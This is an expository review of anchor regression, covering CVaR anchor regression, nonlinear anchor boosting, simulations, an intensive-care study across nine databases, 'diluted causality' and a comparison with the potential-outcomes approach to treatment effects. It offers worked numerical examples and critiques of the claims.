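
### Rare but large shifts

A single γ also magnifies the shifts in every direction by the same factor. Londschien gives an example with two predictors. In 90% of the training data, the first predictor shifts by 1 in either direction, and in the other 10% the second predictor shifts by 3. The mean squared shift is 0.9 for both predictors. Anchor regression therefore protects against shifts within a circle, whose radius reaches 3 only if γ is at least 10. It then also protects against shifts of 3 in the first predictor, which never shifted by more than 1 in training. This unneeded protection makes predictions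 worse in the common environments.

His remedy, CVaR anchor regression, changes the penalty to average the squared mean error over the worst fraction α of environments instead of all of them. (CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is a finance term for the average loss in the worst cases.) With α = 0.1, a γ of 1 is enough to cover the rare shifts in the example. Londschien proves an exact worst-case guarantee like Theorem 4.1 for the new class of shifts. The unexplained part of the error keeps its ordinary average, so an environment does not get more weight merely because its data are noisy, as happens with methods that minimise the total error in the worst environments.

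Rothenhäusler and colleagues had already suggested weighting all groups equally when group sizes are very uneven. That would also work here. If the four shifts define four groups, equal weights cover all four shifts with γ = 2, because the large shifts make up half of the groups. Equal weights would help much less if there were hundreds of groups and only a few had shifted far.

CVaR anchor regression gives a less stable estimate than ordinary anchor regression because its penalty depends on fewer environments. If the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian, ordinary anchor regression with a suitable γ has the same expected error and less variance, so it is the better choice. In Londschien's three simulated examples, where the shifts were not elliptical or the linear model was wrong, lower values of α reduced the error with at least 1,000 observations.

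Londschien also tested the method on New York taxi fares. The training data were about 6 million yellow-taxi trips from July 2019, with the 261 pickup zones as environments, and the test data were 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst zones, which together made up a tenth of the trips, while the overall error stayed about the same. This was true for a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network. But he matched the models by their overall error in April 2020, so the result shows that better settings existed, not whether an analyst could have found them in July 2019.

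## Nonlinear anchor regression and what its results mean causally

Linear anchor regression predicts with a weighted sum of the predictors, which is too rigid if, for example, a drug works only above a certain dose. In the new part of his article, Bühlmann replaces this sum with an arbitrary function f(X), so the error becomes Y − f(X). The rest of the objective stays the same.

Bühlmann wanted a method that works with any existing regression software, including neural networks and random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees). Such software usually minimises the ordinary squared error. Anchor boosting adapts it to the anchor regression objective by changing the data it fits.

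### How anchor boosting works

1. Start with a prediction of zero for every observation.
2. Compute the current errors, regress them on the anchors, and multiply the part that the anchors explain by γ.
3. Fit the chosen learner to these weighted errors, with X as the predictors.
4. Add a small multiple of the fit, by default one tenth, to the current prediction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and stop before the prediction starts to fit noise.

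Suppose the anchors are hospital labels, γ is 7, a patient's error is 2 and the average error in that patient's hospital is 0.5. The weighted error is then (2 − 0.5) + 7 × 0.5 = 5. The hospital's average error contributes 3.5 of this, so the next correction mainly reduces the differences between hospitals.

For random forests, Bühlmann stops boosting where the objective is smallest on the training data, or lets it exceed that minimum by up to 10%. His rule for any learner is to fit a separate, well-tuned model, which may use the anchors as well as X, and never let the boosted prediction have a lower training error than that model. A prediction from X alone with a lower error would probably be fitting noise.

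The algorithm has trouble with large γ because the weighted errors grow with it. In an early version of the software for *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, boosting diverged whenever γ was 50 or more, even with a step size of 0.001. The final version uses decision trees and, after growing each one, computes the leaf values that minimise the anchor objective exactly. This made the step size easy to choose, but the method relies on the structure of trees, so it doesn't work with other learners.

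### A weaker guarantee

The exact worst-case guarantee for linear anchor regression does not carry over to the nonlinear version. Bühlmann instead proves a result about average errors as γ goes to infinity. If the anchors are group labels and a function f has an average error of zero in every group, then its average error stays the same whichever group the new data come from. The spread of the errors, and therefore the expected squared error, may still differ between groups.

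A function like this exists if the anchors are valid instruments, because the true f is then such a function. Bühlmann does not work out when one exists in other cases.

He also suggests that the result covers a group effect five times as large as the one observed, which seems to me too strong a reading of the proof.

The proof requires the average error to be a linear function of the anchor. Coding two groups as 0 and 1 guarantees this only at those two values. Suppose X equals the group label and Y = X². Then f(x) = x predicts Y exactly in both groups, but if the label's effect on X grew from 1 to 5, Y in group 1 would be 25 and the prediction would be 5.

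With continuous anchors, the penalty removes only the linear part of the relation between the errors and the anchors. Bühlmann expects good predictions if the anchors act linearly and f is not too far from linear. For other cases, he sketches a penalty on the relation between the errors and a class of functions of the anchors, but he does not test it.

### Simulations with strong shifts

Bühlmann simulated ten predictors, each equal to A1 + A2 + 2H plus a little noise, where A1 and A2 are anchors and H is a hidden confounder. The response was

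Y = f(X2, X3) − 2A1 + 3H + noise

In the purely nonlinear model, f is a step function that jumps when X2 or X3 crosses a threshold. The partly linear model adds X2 + X3 to this function. Bühlmann trained on 300 observations, tested on 2,000, fixed γ at 7 and averaged the results over 100 runs. The anchors had mean 0 in training. In the test data, their means were around 1 for moderate shifts and around 10 for strong ones.

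He used two learners. One was a random forest. The other fitted a linear regression first and then a forest to whatever the regression had missed. The table gives the reduction in the median absolute error when each learner is anchored, compared with the same learner on its own:

| Model and shift | Forest | Linear regression plus forest |
|---|---|---|
| Purely nonlinear, moderate | 23.2% | 23.5% |
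| Purely nonlinear, strong | 28.6% | 65.6% |
| Partly linear, moderate | 12.5% | 19.5% |
| Partly linear, strong | −100.8% | 83.3% |

In the last row, anchoring doubled the forest's error. Bühlmann attributes this to forests being unable to extrapolate. A forest predicts averages of training responses, so its predictions level off at the edge of the training data, while a linear regression extends its slope beyond that range.

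A rough calculation for the partly linear model, ignoring the steps and the noise in the predictors, fits this explanation. Raising both anchors by 10 raises every predictor by 20. This adds 40 to Y through X2 and X3, while the direct effect of A1 subtracts 20, so Y rises by 20. Because of the confounding, the least squares coefficients sum to 2.67, which gives a predicted rise of 53. With γ = 7 the coefficients sum to 1.56 and the predicted rise is 31. Anchoring therefore corrects a slope that is too steep. But a plain forest never follows that slope beyond the training data. An anchored forest has a flatter curve and levels off at a lower value, which is probably why it fell so far short of the true response.

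The 83.3% improvement looks less impressive given that Bühlmann also reports a median error for the anchored combined learner only 15.2% below that of a plain forest. Together, the two figures imply that the combined learner without anchoring had about five times the error of a plain forest, so anchoring mostly corrected error that the linear regression had introduced. The 15.2% is the relevant gain for someone who would otherwise have used a forest.

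The test was also favourable because both anchors always rose together. By the same rough calculation, the error with γ = 7 is 67% lower than that of least squares when both anchors rise by 10, but 42% lower if only A1 rises and 33% lower if only A2 does.

### Nine intensive-care databases

The evidence from real hospitals is more modest. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* covers 400,000 patients in nine databases from the United States, Europe and China. The team predicted blood creatinine 24 hours ahead and blood lactate 4 hours ahead, as well as whether patients would develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours or circulatory failure within 8 hours.

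For each of the six core databases, the team trained on the other five and tested on the one left out. They set aside three more databases in advance as very different and used them only for testing: a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records, a Chinese children's hospital, and a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infections. They used the database labels as anchors.

For creatinine, anchoring lowered the mean squared error of boosted trees by about 1% on four of the nine databases and by about 3% on the children's hospital data, compared with the same trees at γ = 1. Linear anchor regression improved by 1% to 3% on three databases, including the children's hospital. The study lists no gain from either version on the Amsterdam data or the more recent of two Boston databases. For kidney injury, the standard score for predicting rare events improved by about 4% on the children's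 hospital data and about 1% on some of the others. The results for lactate and circulatory failure were similarly mixed. These are gains at a well-chosen γ, which is hard to pick in advance.

A gain of 1% can still matter. On some databases, anchoring roughly doubled the number of local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model from its own records. But at the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the anchored models, so the largest percentage gain came where the outside data were least useful. A hospital like that would do better to collect a few hundred records of its own.

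The theory assumes that new environments differ only by shifts and that the noise is the same everywhere. The hospital data did not fit these assumptions, because some hospitals were harder to predict than others and the largest errors did not always occur where the shift was largest. The team also tried anchors that violate the assumptions, such as diagnosis codes, which depend on what happened to the patient because staff usually assign them at the end of a stay. Anchoring still improved some predictions. "Invariance, Causality and Robustness" presents this as a sign of robustness to such violations. That robustness is useful in practice, but it also means that the gains are weak evidence for the theory behind the method.

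### Which variables matter

Bühlmann also uses anchor boosting to rank predictors. He shuffles the values of one predictor among the observations, which breaks its link with Y, and computes how much the squared error rises:

importance of Xj = (error after shuffling Xj − original error) / original error

The idea comes from Leo Breiman's work on random forests. Breiman measured the rise in error on observations that a tree had not used, whereas Bühlmann uses the training data and relies on the fitted function not overfitting. A second version uses the median absolute error instead of the squared error.

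In the simulations above, the predictors had an average correlation of 0.97, so hardly any method could have told them apart. Bühlmann therefore gave each predictor its own random dependence on the anchors and kept X2 and X3 as the only ones affecting Y. Over 100 runs, the anchored combined learner picked out these two much more clearly than a standard random forest did. But the combined learner differs from the random forest in including a linear regression as well as in being anchored. Since the true function was partly linear, the regression may account for some of the improvement, and Bühlmann does not show the combined learner's ranking without anchoring.

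### Diluted causality

Anchor regression does not estimate causal effects, so Bühlmann interprets a high rank as "diluted causality", a term he owes to the statistician Ed George. In the linear case, a variable is diluted causal for Y if its coefficient is nonzero as γ goes to infinity. Such variables help explain Y in a way that stays stable under many strong shifts.

They need not have any effect on Y. Suppose that

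H = A + noise
X = H + noise
Y = 2H + noise

The errors Y − bX are uncorrelated with A only if b = 2, so X is diluted causal with a coefficient of 2, even though changing X would not affect Y. Under shifts that come from A, X is a dependable indicator of H and is safe to use for predicting Y, but somebody looking for a treatment would be misled.

Bühlmann orders the ways a variable can be related to Y, from correlation to a nonzero regression coefficient, then to invariance or diluted causality, and finally to causality. Each step is supposed to leave fewer and more meaningful variables. He connects this order with John Tukey's 1954 argument that regression coefficients are more likely than correlations to stay the same across situations.

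He warns that the order is typical but can fail, even at the step from correlation to regression. For example, suppose people step on a scale fully dressed, and the weight of their clothes is uncorrelated with their body weight. A regression of body weight on the scale reading and the clothing weight still gives clothing weight a coefficient of −1, because body weight is the reading minus the clothing weight. The order follows mathematically only for a particular definition of causality, a suitable class of perturbations and faithfulness.

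Bühlmann also considers defining causality as invariance under a chosen class of perturbations. If the class is rich enough and does not change the equation for Y, this definition agrees with the usual one based on structural equations. With a smaller class, more variables may count as causes. Didelez discussed the proposal in her comment. In the rejoinder, Bühlmann called her thoughts inspiring and recommended them to readers, but did not discuss the proposal further.

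### Wager on effects in other populations

Wager compared invariance with the potential-outcomes framework that goes back to Neyman. As Bühlmann reports it, the potential-outcomes framework is used to estimate average treatment effects within a study under as few assumptions as possible. It allows every person to respond differently to the treatment and doesn't require the people to be a random sample from any population. Invariance requires stronger assumptions, but it addresses what will happen in a population nobody has studied yet.

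The two approaches also start from different questions. In *A Bayesian reflection of "Invariance, Causality and Robustness"*, Yao (2021) points out that in open-ended observational data, researchers do not know which input is the treatment and which are background variables. Bühlmann looks for the causes of a given effect, whereas a clinical trial measures what a given treatment does. Wager likewise noted that potential outcomes become cumbersome when there are many possible treatments.

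Wager's example was GAIN, a Californian programme of job training and job search for people on welfare. Its average effect differed between counties, but its effects for people with the same covariates, or background characteristics, appeared stable.

Suppose, for illustration, that the programme raises yearly earnings by $1,000 for people who did not finish school and by $200 for everyone else. The average effect is $840 in a county where 80% did not finish school and $440 in one where 30% did not. The average differs between the counties, but the two conditional effects are the same, so anyone who knows what share of people in a third county did not finish school can calculate its average. However, estimates for small groups are imprecise, so effects can look stable merely because there are too few data to reveal a difference.

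Bühlmann replied that the invariance framework can accommodate this, and proposed the model

Y ← T τ(X) + (1 − T) μ(X) + effect of A + effect of H + noise

where T is 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for the others, and A could be the county. He calls τ the treatment effect, but in the equation as printed τ(X) is the treated person's expected outcome before the contributions of A and H, and μ(X) is the untreated person's. The effect is therefore τ(X) − μ(X).

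He suggests fitting the model by anchor boosting with causal forests, Wager and Susan Athey's version of random forests for estimating how a treatment effect varies between people. The method would not require the treatment to be random among people with the same covariates. If A were a valid instrument, a nonlinear instrumental-variable method could recover the true conditional effect despite hidden confounders. Otherwise the anchors would only make the estimates more stable under shifts.

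The proposal comes without a simulation or an analysis of the GAIN data. In the model, a county can raise or lower everybody's earnings by the same amount, but there is no term for a county that runs a better programme. Bühlmann agreed with Wager that combining invariance with varying treatment effects needs much more work, and added that deciding which variables are anchors and which are covariates may matter even more here.

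### Replicability

More broadly, Bühlmann says that diluted causal coefficients replicate. These coefficients, obtained for infinite γ, are the same in two populations that differ by shifts of the kind the anchors produce. He refers to Rothenhäusler and colleagues for the mathematics and an application to real data.

The earlier example in which A acts on the hidden confounder H shows this property. In that example, H = A + noise, X = H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, where each noise term has variance 1. If A has variance 1 in one study and 9 in another, least squares gives a coefficient of 2.33 in the first and 2.82 in the second. Anchor regression with infinite γ gives 3 in both, so two research teams using it would agree, but the causal effect of X on Y is 1.
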